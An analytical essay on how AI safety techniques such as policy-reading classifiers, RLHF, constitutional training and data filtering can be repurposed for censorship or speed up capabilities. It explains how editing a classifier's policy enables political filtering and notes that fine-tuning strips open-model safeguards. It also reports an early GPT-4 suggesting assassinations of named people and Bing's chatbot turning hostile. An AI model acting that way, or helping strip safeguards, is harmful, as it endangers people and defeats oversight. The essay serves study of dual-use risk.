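# How AI safety techniques are adopted, adapted and misused, and how researchers can anticipate it

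## What a safety technique is and who takes it up

A safety technique is a method, tool, test or policy originally developed to reduce harm from AI systems. Adoption begins when another institution starts to use it or when it moves from a research paper into a product, and the new users may have quite different goals from its developers. One example is the safety classifier, a separate model that reads a chatbot's incoming requests or outgoing answers and blocks those in a forbidden category. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has released one that anyone can download and that has no fixed list of categories. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), the operator writes a policy in ordinary prose and the classifier applies it, so changing the policy requires no retraining. One operator could use it to block weapons instructions, while another could use the same download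 to try to block criticism of the government.

Some safety classifiers include political categories from the start, alongside categories such as violence. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a convening on open AI models, lists the topics that several filters cover. For one filter, Beaver-Dam-7B, these include politics and controversial topics as well as weapons and terrorism. Qwen3Guard, from the Chinese company Alibaba, has categories for both politically sensitive topics and violence. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) defines the political category narrowly, as deliberate falsehoods about government actions, historical events or public figures, and does not include criticism. In practice, the classifier flags more than this definition covers. Chu, Wang and Huang (2026), in *TWGuard*, tested it on 665 prompts from Taiwan. In its strict setting,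 it wrongly flagged 21 harmless prompts, 18 of which touched on politics, including a request for a neutral statement on the war in Ukraine in the voice of Taiwan's president. The sample is small, and a more lenient setting produces about a third as many false alarms, but a safety tool can still end up restricting political talk without anyone intending to censor it.

### Where techniques attach to a model

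Developers make a large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, in stages. In pre-training, they train a neural network to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous collection of documents. This produces a base model, which has learned a great deal but does not reliably follow instructions. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. In deployment, developers release the assistant to users, usually with hidden instructions (a system prompt) and some filters.

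The stage a technique belongs to matters a good deal. In *Position*, a paper on how alignment methods can serve censors, Ball and Hackemann (2026) compare what a person needs to intervene at each stage. Reworking the training data requires control of the whole training pipeline, very large computing resources and a lot of expertise, and it has the deepest effects. Post-training requires access to the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and moderate to high resources. Rewriting a system prompt requires almost no resources and takes effect immediately, but it doesn't change the underlying model.

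Data filtering is a pre-training technique in which the developer removes documents on a dangerous subject so that the model never learns it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered out biology that might help someone build a biological weapon. They cleared about 92 per cent of the documents with a keyword list, scored the rest with a small text classifier, and removed those above a threshold. The whole procedure used less than 1 per cent of the computation that training took. The filtered models resisted relearning the knowledge through up to 10,000 steps of further training on the dangerous material, but they could still use such material when a user pasted it into the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues say the method can work for other domains. Another developer could change the subject being filtered by replacing the keyword list and the set of labelled examples.

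Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a post-training technique that is now standard in commercial chatbots. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divide it into three steps. First, people compare the chatbot's outputs and mark the ones they prefer. The developer then trains a reward model, a second network that predicts those preferences and can give any output a score. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the chatbot so that its outputs score as highly as possible, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. These steps don't specify whose preferences to use. Casper and colleagues note that OpenAI selected raters for their agreement with its own researchers' judgments.

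In guideline-based training, a written set of principles replaces the human raters. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has a model criticise and revise its own answers against such principles, then uses the resulting preferences in reinforcement learning. OpenAI teaches its models to reason over written policies before they answer. These documents can be long. The 2026 revision of Claude's constitution has 39 sections and about 34,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), according to *Constitutional adapters* (2026). Ball and Hackemann observe that editing a document takes less technical work than collecting new ratings and refitting a reward model, and this is true for anyone who edits it.

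Safety classifiers operate at deployment and don't change the main model. Most are trained on labelled examples, without the policy behind the labels. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Anthropic, starts from written lists of permitted content, such as explanations of high-school chemistry, and forbidden content, such as how to purify restricted chemicals. A language model generates examples of both, and the developers train the classifier on them. To cover a new danger, they edit the lists and generate new training examples.

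An activation probe is a classifier that uses a language model's activations, the internal numbers the model computes while processing text, instead of the words themselves. In the simplest version, the probe multiplies each of a token's activations by a learned weight and adds up the results. It then averages these sums over all the tokens in the request and flags the request if the average passes a threshold. Because the main model has already computed the activations, the probe adds very little computation. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports lower error rates than a language-model classifier's with less than a ten-thousandth of the computation, and Google now runs such probes on Gemini to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. The researchers also found that probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones until redesigned.

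Capability evaluations and frontier safety policies affect the developer's decisions without changing the model. A capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something dangerous. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes how OpenAI simulated an attacker by retraining the larger of these two open models to be as harmful as its staff could make it in biology and cyber operations, then comparing the result with open models already available. On most of the biological tests, at least one existing model came close to matching the retrained model, and OpenAI concluded that the release would not significantly advance what open models can do in biology.

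A frontier safety policy is a developer's published set of rules that sets out, before such results come in, which measures apply once its models reach stated levels of dangerous capability. One such level in Anthropic's policy was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In 2025 the company could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached this level, so it switched on stricter safeguards. The same policy also led to the classifiers that Sharma and colleagues developed.

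### Who takes them up

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, invent many of the techniques and are usually the first to use them. They control every stage, from training data to system prompt. Far more firms build on somebody else's model, as a bank might for a customer-service assistant. If such a firm can reach the model only through an online interface, it can write a system prompt and add filters but cannot change the model's training. Discord, the chat platform, was among the outside organisations that tried OpenAI's policy-reading classifier before its release.

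Security vendors sell filters, monitoring and testing as products. Insurers offer cover against losses from AI systems and can require particular safeguards as a condition. Governments can require a technique by law as regulators, and as customers they can write it into a contract or refuse to buy a product because of it.

Another group is the users of open models, whose weights anyone can download. These users can change the model in any way they like. O'Brien and colleagues call this the defining difficulty of open-model safety, and they cite several results in which a few hundred steps of further training, or fewer, undid the safeguards. Other users may add safeguards. Chu and colleagues at Chunghwa Telecom, a Taiwanese telephone company, retrained Llama Guard, a free classifier from Meta, on 16,267 local examples with a single graphics processor. This raised the share of unsafe prompts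 it caught from 56 to 94 per cent. A version trained on only 1,078 examples did nearly as well overall, but with more false alarms.

That result affects who deserves attention. Ball and Hackemann concentrate on states and the original model developers, arguing that downstream firms have fewer resources and reach fewer people. The argument about reach seems right, but the one about resources is weaker for classifiers, because a firm can change what a classifier allows and forbids with about a thousand labelled examples and one rather old processor.

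### Four outcomes

Once somebody adopts a safety technique, four things can come of it:

- Use as intended: the adopter applies the technique to the harm its developers had in mind, and the harm becomes less likely or less severe.
- Capability spillover: the technique makes AI systems more able or more profitable, and so speeds up their development.
- Repurposing: the adopter uses the technique for an aim its developers did not intend, such as censorship.
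- Adoption in name: the adopter takes the label or the outward form, without the reduction in risk that the technique was meant to bring.

These outcomes can occur together, and all four are possible for safety classifiers. There are reported cases of classifiers being used as intended and of their being repurposed, while capability spillover and adoption in name are inferred from what classifiers make possible. Classifiers do serve their intended purpose, at least on the developer's own figures. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that jailbreaks, prompts that get round a model's safeguards, succeeded 86 per cent of the time without the company's first-generation classifiers and 4.4 per cent of the time with them.

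The same work also has commercial value. Sharma and colleagues aim for safeguards that make it possible to deploy scientifically advanced models widely, which is both a safety goal and a business goal. Their classifiers added 23.7 per cent to the cost of running the model. Anthropic reports that the next generation adds roughly 1 per cent and refuses only 0.05 per cent of harmless requests. A developer who can block dangerous answers that cheaply has less reason to withhold the model. Neither source measures whether this has brought any release forward.

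Repurposing a safety filter takes little more than changing its list of what to block. The *Financial Times* reported that a Chinese chatbot, Yi-large, wrote an answer critical of Xi Jinping and then replaced it with a refusal. Ball and Hackemann, who relay the report, presume that a keyword or model-based filter on top of the chatbot was responsible. Filters that accept any list are also becoming common. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) describes another classifier that accepts a free-form policy, and *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes an open-weights classifier that, like Anthropic's, learns from a written constitution. HaloGuard's constitution also lists what the filter must let through, including journalism and historical discussion. Written rules can therefore protect speech as well as suppress it, but whoever edits them can remove that protection.

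Repurposing can be harmless, and its boundaries are blurred. OpenAI suggests that its classifier could help a games forum find posts about cheating or a review site find fake reviews, though neither use has much to do with harm from AI. A censor could run a list of banned content through the same software in the same way, so the difference must lie in the aim and in who bears the consequences. Ball and Hackemann's test for the clear cases counts a use as misuse if it violates internationally recognised human rights, or if it serves a few powerful actors at the expense of users who can neither see nor contest the decision.

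Suppose, as an example of adoption in name, that a company in Taipei installs Llama Guard unmodified and tells its customers that a leading safety filter protects its chatbot. The statement would be true, but in Chu and colleagues' test the unmodified classifier missed 58 of 133 unsafe prompts (43.6 per cent), many of them in local slang or phrased as mock-innocent questions. Meta does not list Mandarin among the languages this classifier supports, so the fault would lie more with the buyer, who never checked, than with the tool. Chu and colleagues do not report that any company has done this. The example shows only how a technique that works in one setting can offer little protection in another, even under the same name.

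### What dual use means here

A safety technique is dual-use when the same steps serve both a protective and a harmful aim. The term has an older sense, for goods and knowledge with both civil and military uses. Ball and Hackemann give the usual example of nuclear physics, which led to both power stations and bombs. The older sense fits badly here, because a ministry that filters political opinions out of a chatbot, or an owner who tunes one to his own views, is putting a civilian product to another civilian use.

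AI researchers also apply the term "dual-use" to information, such as virology that helps both vaccine makers and attackers. O'Brien and colleagues use it this way, as does *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), which treats filtering as the remedy. Filtering is itself a dual-use technique, because a method that removes a model's knowledge of a pathogen can just as easily remove its knowledge of a historical massacre.

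Repurposing also differs from general misuse of AI models, in which an outsider, such as a would-be poisoner, tries to get past the safeguards and exploit what the model can do. In repurposing, the person doing the harm normally owns the safeguards or can give orders to those who do, and the safeguards work as that person wishes. Stronger safeguards can therefore reduce misuse but make repurposing worse. A classifier that nobody can jailbreak stops both the poisoner and a student looking for a forbidden chapter of her country's history. Ball and Hackemann discuss the view that jailbreaks are therefore a kind of insurance for freedom, like the private networks that people use to get round internet censorship. They do not accept that alignment research should stop, because criminals and terrorists would find models much easier to use without safeguards.

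## Working out what else a technique can do

Researchers can work out many of a technique's other uses on paper, before anyone has adopted it. They first describe what the technique does, leaving out what it is for. They then identify its target, the part that determines what counts as good or bad. The target is the rated preferences in RLHF, the written principles in guideline-based training, the forbidden category in a safety classifier, and the topic in a data filter. Finally, they replace the target with a different one and ask which parts of the method still work unchanged.

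The description of a technique has to leave out its purpose because the usual names obscure what else the technique could be used for. "Harmlessness training" trains a model to give the answers that some judge prefers, and the judge may prefer anything, although the name suggests that the training could only make a model harmless. Similarly, a safety classifier blocks messages that match a given description. Ball and Hackemann call alignment methods "purpose-agnostic tools" for this reason. They quote a definition of alignment as making AI systems behave in line with human intentions and values, which doesn't specify whose intentions those are.

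### Who could make the replacement

A replacement that works in theory may still be inaccessible to nearly everyone. Ball and Hackemann compare the three stages on access, computing resources, expertise, ease of change and depth of effect.

| | Data filtering before training | Post-training | Deployment-time controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | the pre-training pipeline | the model's weights | the running system |
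| Computing resources | very high | moderate to high | negligible to moderate |
| Technical expertise | high | moderate to high | low to moderate |
| Ease of change | moderate to difficult | moderate | easy |
| Depth of effect | fundamental | persistent | superficial |

The deepest effects are also the hardest to achieve. A model cannot produce information missing from its training data unless somebody supplies it later, in post-training or in the prompt. A keyword list is enough to filter out a name or an event, but filtering out a viewpoint takes a trained classifier, which better language models are making easier to build. Post-training alters the weights, but further training or a clever prompt can get around the change. The owner of a deployment-time control can alter or withdraw it at once, which Ball and Hackemann see as an advantage for a censor under scrutiny.

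These ratings are judgments and have no units. The "very high" computing cost of data filtering is for training a whole model. The filter itself uses little compute, as O'Brien and colleagues' work on dangerous biology showed. A company that is about to train a model anyway can therefore change the filtered topic with very little extra compute, while anyone else would have to train a whole model to do it. This makes the table a much better guide to what outsiders can do than to what the developer can do.

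### Why written principles are easier to redirect than ratings

In RLHF, the target is spread across tens of thousands of human comparisons. To change it, a developer has to choose or brief raters differently and then repeat the whole procedure.

Guideline-based training removes most of that work. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), the Anthropic paper that introduced the method, replaced the human labels for harmfulness with about ten principles. One of its four stated motives was to avoid collecting new labels "when altering the objective". The researchers wanted to speed up research, but the method makes it easier for anyone to change the objective.

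The method has two stages. In the first, a model answers a prompt designed to provoke a harmful reply, criticises its own answer against a principle drawn at random, and rewrites it. The developer then trains the model on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, the newly trained model produces two answers to each prompt, and a language model picks the one that better fits a principle. The developer trains a preference model on these choices and uses its scores to guide reinforcement learning.

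The principles enter this process only as text, in the request for a critique and in the multiple-choice question. Someone could replace that text and run the same procedure, but they would need prompts on the new subject, the model's weights and enough computing power for another training run. The language model must also be able to judge by the new principles. Bai and colleagues found that larger models were better at recognising harm, but this doesn't establish that they would be equally good at recognising, say, disloyalty to a party line.

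Developers have already replaced one constitution with another for legitimate reasons. In 2023 Anthropic trained two models by the same method, one on its own constitution and one on a constitution that about 1,000 Americans had helped draft. According to *AI Governance and Accountability* (2024), the two documents shared roughly half of their concepts and values. *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023) describes constitutions written to discourage particular traits, such as a stated desire for power, and another based on the single principle of doing what is best for humanity. The Swiss project behind *Apertus* (2025), a family of open models, has written its own charter based on Switzerland's constitutional values and democratic traditions.

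Written principles have the compensating advantage that people can read them. In *Living constitutions*, Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026) argue that countries building national models should write their own constitutions with public participation. They point out that preference data leave a model's values unstated, while a document can be cited and argued with. This helps only if the developer publishes the document and trains the model on it. Beltoft and colleagues also simulated their drafting process and found that it stayed stable when half the participating citizens had bad intentions, provided that people with good intentions held three quarters of the seats on the deciding committee. That assumption excludes the case that worries Ball and Hackemann, in which the people who write the principles act in bad faith.

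### Whether better alignment means more misuse

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, take the worry much further. Their subject is artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI that surpasses humans in virtually all cognitive work. They call a system aligned if it tries to do what its designers or users want. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A misaligned AGI is dangerous. Power and resources help with almost any goal, so a system with the wrong goals has a reason to take them from people.
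2. An aligned AGI is dangerous too, because it serves the people it is aligned with even if they want to dominate everybody else.
3. Many current alignment techniques make systems more predictable, more useful and easier to control in detail. A person who wants to misuse a system needs exactly these qualities, so the techniques plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse.
4. This is a fact about current techniques and doesn't follow from the concept of alignment. In principle, some approaches could reduce the danger from misaligned systems without increasing misuse.

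They defend the claim about misaligned systems against two objections. The first is that extreme power may serve a goal no better than moderate power. They reply that some goals, such as maximising pleasure, have no natural limit, and that a vastly superior system could take power with little difficulty. The second is that an AGI might run on a collection of learned habits, with no single goal to maximise. They reply that planning is too useful for such a system to lack it, and that habits selected for their usefulness could include seeking power. Even so, they regard the premise as no more than credible.

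The claim about obedience depends on whom the system serves. If it served everyone whose interests matter morally, there would be nobody outside the group for it to harm, and the conceptual argument would fail. The claim also depends on whether the system keeps to its masters' present goals or updates its goals as theirs change, since a long plan of misuse needs the second kind of obedience. Approaches that might avoid the tradeoff include systems that follow habits instead of planning, goals with built-in limits ("have fun tonight"), and alignment with a very wide group of people. These are research directions that a developer could not simply adopt now.

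Their verdicts on existing techniques are more useful to someone with a technique in hand, and they hold up unevenly.

**Learning from feedback.** This group includes RLHF and guideline-based training. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung conclude that it plausibly raises misuse risk, because training for helpfulness and honesty makes a model better at supplying dangerous information. Training for harmlessness counteracts this, but they argue that a model without the helpfulness training would be much less dangerous in the first place. In *Safeguarding the safeguards*, Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023) recount that OpenAI first used RLHF to make GPT-4 as helpful as possible, then used it again to make the model less harmful. A tester of the early version reported that it tried to satisfy any request. When he played an anti-AI radical, it suggested assassinating leaders of the field, by name.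 This is one tester's account, but it fits the replacement test well, because the same method raised or lowered misuse risk depending on what it trained the model to do. That training target is therefore the most important thing to specify when assessing RLHF.

Whether better alignment increases misuse also depends on who wants to misuse the system. Guest and colleagues use the term "bad principal problem" for cases in which the actor a system is aligned with wants to misuse it. Better alignment does harm in those cases. But if a customer wants to misuse the model and the developer wants it to refuse, better alignment with the developer reduces misuse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung's argument is therefore strong for misuse by designers and those who can coerce them, but weaker for misuse by customers.

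Representation engineering means reading a model's internal representations and altering them to change its behaviour. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think it raises the risk of misuse, but they note that it requires access to activations, which only the designers have for a closed model. If the model is open, anyone who downloads the weights can access its activations too.

A corrigible system lets people correct its goals, which also lets them redirect it. The replacement test supports this. If a thief or a dictator replaces the legitimate overseer as the person giving corrections, the mechanism works as before. Checking who has the authority to correct the system would help, but not against a legitimate owner with bad aims.

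Robustness research develops ways to keep a model's behaviour stable when inputs are unusual or hostile. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung judge it favourably because it could stop people from misusing models through adversarial prompts and isn't meant to give a model new goals. They see no equally direct path from it to a misuse catastrophe. This verdict holds up worst under the replacement test, because robustness protects a censor's refusals as firmly as a safety team's. Ball and Hackemann make the same point about more accurate classifiers. The two pairs disagree largely because they have different harms in mind. Robustness may well reduce the chance that an outsider uses a powerful system for mass murder, while giving the system's owner firmer control over what users can find out.

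**AI control** methods are meant to keep a model safe even if it is working against its safeguards. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung find them promising and suggest that, to prevent misuse, the methods could draw on more specific information about who uses which systems and how. That suggestion should also be checked for other uses, because a record of who asked a chatbot what would be as useful to a secret police force as to a safety team.

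Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung themselves describe the whole matter as "necessarily speculative" and don't conclude that alignment work should stop.

### Interpretability, evaluations and datasets

Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, has produced a technique called steering, in which researchers find a pattern in the activations that accompanies some behaviour, then strengthen or weaken it while the model runs. The behaviour can be almost anything. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) reports experiments in steering models both towards and away from behaviours such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and warns that "controllability should not be conflated with alignment". A company could start from the same research whether it wanted a more flattering chatbot or a more candid one. The survey *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025)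 notes that people have also used interpretability findings to undo models' safeguards. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) recommends that practical systems keep a separate safeguard that runs after the model has produced its output.

Steering is also a case where replacing the target can fail. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) finds steering powerful for regulating a model's mood but unreliable for constraints on facts or identity. A censor who wanted a model to deny a particular event would probably do better with an output filter. Side effects are another obstacle. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, a steered model could pass every benchmark the experimenters had chosen to protect and still lose abilities that those benchmarks did not cover. Researchers can't discover either limit by reasoning alone, so those who suspect a serious second use may have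 to test a harmless version of it.

Finding the pattern, the first half of the method, also has protective uses. *What Can We Actually Steer?* proposes "watchdog" classifiers that would detect when a model drifts into hallucination or sycophancy as it answers.

An evaluation scores a model's answers to a set of questions, and someone then uses the score to make a decision. The questions and the scoring rule determine what the evaluation tests for. Ball and Hackemann relay a report that China's internet regulator requires developers to test their models for "safe" answers with 20,000 to 70,000 questions, and to keep a further 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that models must refuse, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. This procedure closely resembles a safety evaluation with a refusal dataset.

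For evaluations and datasets, the test should also cover by-products, because second uses often come from them. OpenAI had to build a deliberately harmful version of one of its open models to estimate the worst that an attacker could do with them. Anyone who repeats that procedure ends up with a dangerous model as well as a measurement. A filter for dangerous biology likewise has to separate the dangerous documents from the rest, and the discarded documents would be useful to someone who wanted to train a model on that material.

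Some documented second uses of harmful-content datasets are protective. Bai and colleagues trained models to be harmless using prompts that paid workers had written to provoke a model into harmful replies. Sharma and colleagues point out that the labelled examples they generate for their classifiers can also be used to train other safeguards, such as activation probes. A dataset can therefore remain in use after the technique it was made for is abandoned, so researchers should examine it separately from the technique.

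### Three techniques worked through

The table below applies the test to a classifier that reads its policy as text, to guideline-based training and to data filtering.

| | Policy-reading classifier | Guideline-based training | Data filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function, without the purpose | compares a message with a written policy and labels it | has a model rewrite and compare answers by written principles, then trains on the results | removes documents on a topic before training |
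| Target | the policy | the principles | the keyword list and labelled examples |
| Harmful replacement | criticism of the government | agreement with the owner's opinions | a historical massacre |
| What works unchanged | the whole classifier | the critique, comparison and reinforcement learning steps | the filtering and training software |
| What needs new work | a new policy text | new principles, prompts on the new subject, another training run | a new list, new examples, a full pre-training run |
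| Who could do it | anyone who runs a chatbot or forum and can host the classifier | anyone with the weights and the computing power to train them | the few organisations that pre-train large models |

The classifier needs the least new work to be used for censorship. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* advertises the approach as "bring-your-own-policy". But a would-be censor who downloads the classifier must also control a service that people use, preferably one that they cannot easily leave.

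Unlike the other techniques, data filtering can be directly misused only by the few who have access to a model's training data. This makes harm less likely but no less severe. A gap in the training data affects every product built on the model, and no refusal message alerts users to it. Some of the companies with access answer to governments that have an interest in such gaps. Actors without access can still influence the training data indirectly by changing the public text that developers collect.

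### If nearly every tool passes

One objection is that almost any tool would pass this test, since even a spreadsheet can hold a charity's accounts or a list of people to arrest. Ball and Hackemann consider the similar case of Microsoft Word, which anyone can use to draft a radical pamphlet and which nobody expects Microsoft to police. They also concede that a government can censor AI without any alignment technique, by banning the models it dislikes.

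The objection is right that knowing only that a technique has a harmful use tells a researcher very little. It is more useful to ask how much easier the technique makes the harm for a particular actor, compared with the best means that actor already has. This requires naming the actor, working out what they can do today, and estimating how much money, time or staff the technique would save them, or how much public attention it would help them avoid.

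A ministry that blocks messages by keyword misses paraphrases and also blocks harmless mentions, which annoys users and makes the censorship conspicuous. The method behind *HaloGuard 1.0* includes writing harmless examples that resemble the forbidden ones in topic and vocabulary but differ in intent. With such examples, the ministry could build a more precise filter that lets through an approved history of a protest but blocks a sympathetic one, and fewer people would notice the censorship.

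The ministry would save much less from a technique that cuts the cost of labelling. A state that can demand tens of thousands of test questions from its companies can also pay for tens of thousands of ratings, so replacing those ratings with ten written principles is only a convenience. The principles are worth more to the owner of a chatbot company who wants the model to share his opinions by next month and whose staff might balk at briefing raters to favour those opinions. In general, making models easier to redirect seems to add most to the power of people who already have access to a model but lack the staff or patience to use that access.

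The comparison changes as techniques spread. Before classifiers could take a written policy as input, a small firm needed labelled examples to change what a filter blocked. Chu and colleagues' smaller experiment used about a thousand. With OpenAI's classifier, the firm needs a page of text, although Digital Watch's *OpenAI unveils new gpt-oss-safeguard models for adaptive content safety* describes the model as computationally intensive. That classifier made filters easier to change. A second free classifier with the same ability adds much less, so its developers bear less responsibility, unless it is far more accurate or far cheaper to run.

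Lower costs also help defenders, so an estimate of a technique's effects should include their savings. Nobody has yet estimated the savings for both defenders and people who would misuse any of these techniques. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung treat ease of misuse and access to the model as the central factors but quantify neither. They recommend that technical papers on alignment include a short assessment of dual-use risks. Such an assessment would be more useful if it named a specific actor, the means that actor already has, and how much the technique would likely save them.

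## Estimating how much a safety technique speeds up AI development

Capability spillover can happen without anyone misusing a technique, and RLHF is the best-documented example. Researchers at OpenAI worked on it largely for safety reasons, and five years later the company used it to train ChatGPT. In 2023, two people who knew this history well disagreed about how much RLHF had sped up AI development. Their disagreement shows what an estimate for any other technique has to include.

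### How RLHF became a product

Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 until the start of 2021, thought the simplest plausible way to align an AI system was to have people rate its actions by their likely consequences, then train it towards the highly rated ones. He expected simple versions of this to have problems, because consequences are hard to judge and a capable system might behave well only until nobody could stop it. In his more elaborate schemes, AI systems would help the human judges, but these schemes also required learning from expensive human judgments, which most machine-learning researchers he talked to considered impractical. He wanted to get the basic method working so that people would start on its deeper problems.

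*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), a joint paper from OpenAI and DeepMind, was the first demonstration. People watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one. Their choices trained the reward model for a simulated robot or an Atari-playing agent. About an hour of human time was enough to teach a backflip, which nobody knew how to specify as a formula. One reason the paper gives for the work is the worry that AI systems will pursue objectives that differ from ours. The commercial use was also visible from the beginning, because the other reason is that reinforcement learning would be useful for many more tasks if it could handle goals that are hard to write down.

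Christiano tried the method on a language model in 2017, but the results did not justify a larger project. His colleague Geoffrey Irving started a bigger team in 2018, and *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to a version of GPT-2. After training on 5,000 human comparisons, the model continued stories in a chosen style, and raters preferred its continuations to the original model's 86 per cent of the time. The method worked less well for summarising. After 60,000 comparisons, the models mostly copied whole sentences, possibly because raters used copying as a quick sign of accuracy.

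Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, supervised their raters more closely and got a much stronger result. Raters preferred the summaries of a model with 1.3 billion parameters (the weights that training adjusts), trained with human feedback, to human-written ones 61 per cent of the time. For a model ten times its size, trained only to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43 per cent. The team still gave long-term safety as part of its motivation, but it had also found that feedback could substitute for making a model larger, which is expensive.

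OpenAI then applied the method to its customers' requests. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors to write good answers and rank the models' answers, and called the resulting models InstructGPT. Raters preferred the output of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to that of GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters and none of this training. When both models had 175 billion parameters, raters preferred InstructGPT 85 per cent of the time. The final training run for the larger InstructGPT used 1.6 per cent as much computation as GPT-3's original training. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for its customers' tasks, OpenAI would currently get more for its money from alignment than from training larger models.

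This comparison measured how well the models did what customers asked. It doesn't show that the small model knew as much as the large one, and RLHF at first lowered scores on several academic tests. Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) gives an example of how the answers changed. When asked to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, GPT-3 might start with theories of gravity and the Big Bang, while InstructGPT said that people went to the Moon and took pictures.

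OpenAI made the InstructGPT models the default on its API on 27 January 2022, after customers had been trying them for more than a year (*Aligning language models to follow instructions*, 2022). The company said this was the first time it had applied its alignment research to its product. It released ChatGPT that November. OpenAI first trained ChatGPT to imitate dialogues written by people, then used RLHF with much the same methods as for InstructGPT. UBS analysts estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users by January 2023.

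Developers still use RLHF, but human ratings are now one of several sources of feedback. Others include written documents, such as Claude's constitution and the safety policies OpenAI has used in training since its o1 model of late 2024. Reinforcement learning has also spread to mathematics and programming, where software can check answers without human raters. Someone who improves how human ratings are collected today is therefore working on a smaller part of training than Ouyang and colleagues were.

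### The dispute over ChatGPT

Early in 2023 Christiano published a defence of his work on RLHF, partly against the charge that RLHF makes AI more profitable and so hastens dangerous capabilities. He replied that RLHF had little effect on revenue at that point, because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well. He also argued that safety researchers would probably have little effect on the pace of AI development in general, because they are a small fraction of the field, they aren't trying to accelerate it, and extra effort in a crowded field brings diminishing returns.

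Oliver Habryka, who runs an online forum for discussing AI risk, disagreed. ChatGPT had just set off a race between Google and Microsoft, and he estimated that ChatGPT's effect was equivalent to about $10 billion of added investment in AI capabilities. He attributed most of that effect to RLHF, which he saw as the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3.

Christiano found the figure unreasonable until Habryka explained what total he meant. Habryka guessed that AI investment in 2023 came to between $200 billion and $500 billion, including internal spending by companies such as Google. Ten billion dollars is 5 per cent of the lower figure and 2 per cent of the higher one, and Christiano accepted an increase of that size. He guessed that 2 to 5 per cent more investment would bring AGI forward by one to two weeks, or by less than a week if the increase lasted only a year. If progress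 were proportional to investment, a one-year increase of 2 to 5 per cent would produce 7 to 18 extra days of progress. Diminishing returns would reduce that, so his guess of less than a week is plausible, if a little low.

They still disagreed about the effect of ChatGPT's release as a whole. Christiano thought it had brought AGI one to four weeks closer, while Habryka thought eight to sixteen. Much of the gap comes from Habryka counting each dollar of investment drawn in by ChatGPT three to five times, because he believed this money would go more directly towards AGI than most AI investment. Applying that multiplier to Christiano's one to two weeks gives three to ten weeks. Habryka also allowed for a small chance that ChatGPT had made a huge difference to the race between companies.

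Christiano's estimate of his own effect was much smaller. He guessed "wildly" that his work on RLHF and early language models between 2017 and 2020 had sped up progress by a few tenths of a per cent over that period and brought powerful AI perhaps a few days closer. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3 per cent of four years is a little over four days.

All of these inputs are uncertain. Another participant doubted that companies could spend so much so quickly, and put the major companies' total for 2023 nearer $50 billion. Habryka's $10 billion would be 20 per cent of that total, but his estimate would probably need to be lowered too, because he had defended it as a plausible share of the larger total.

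Christiano also worried about double counting. If ChatGPT gets credit for $10 billion of investment, then GPT-3, better chips and Google's decisions deserve credit too, and the credits could soon add up to more than the total investment. He later conceded part of this point. Suppose investment typically swings by $100 billion because of 100 independent causes. Each cause could then move investment by $10 billion up or down, because the squares of independent effects add up (100 × 10² = 100²). Some causes raise investment while others lower it, so one cause can have a large effect and the others can still have large effects too.

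### Whether supervised training would have done as well

Christiano and Habryka agreed that much depended on what OpenAI could have done without RLHF. The obvious alternative was supervised training, in which a model imitates good answers. Ouyang and colleagues compared the two, and raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model to a supervised model of the same size about 73 per cent of the time. They preferred it to GPT-3 in 85 per cent of comparisons. These win rates are about 1.0 and 1.7 in log odds, the scale on which reward models predict preferences. By this rough measure, RLHF accounted for a little over half of the improvement over GPT-3.

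That probably overstates RLHF's advantage, because better supervised methods existed by 2022. VentureBeat's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT and GPT-3.5 series as GPT-4 rumors fly* quotes a description of two OpenAI models released that year. The earlier one was trained to imitate human-written answers and its own highest-scoring answers, while the later one used RLHF. Christiano had seen direct comparisons in which the later model was only modestly better. He thought ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was free and conversational, and because the public hadn't noticed how much models had improved since GPT-3.

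However, a chatbot's worst answers may be a better basis for comparison than its average quality, because companies worry about them when deciding whether to release it. One participant suggested that RLHF made more difference to the worst answers. Habryka took it as evidence for this when Microsoft's Bing chatbot turned hostile towards some users in February 2023. The writer Gwern guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and Habryka concluded that the next-best method produced a chatbot no company could sell.

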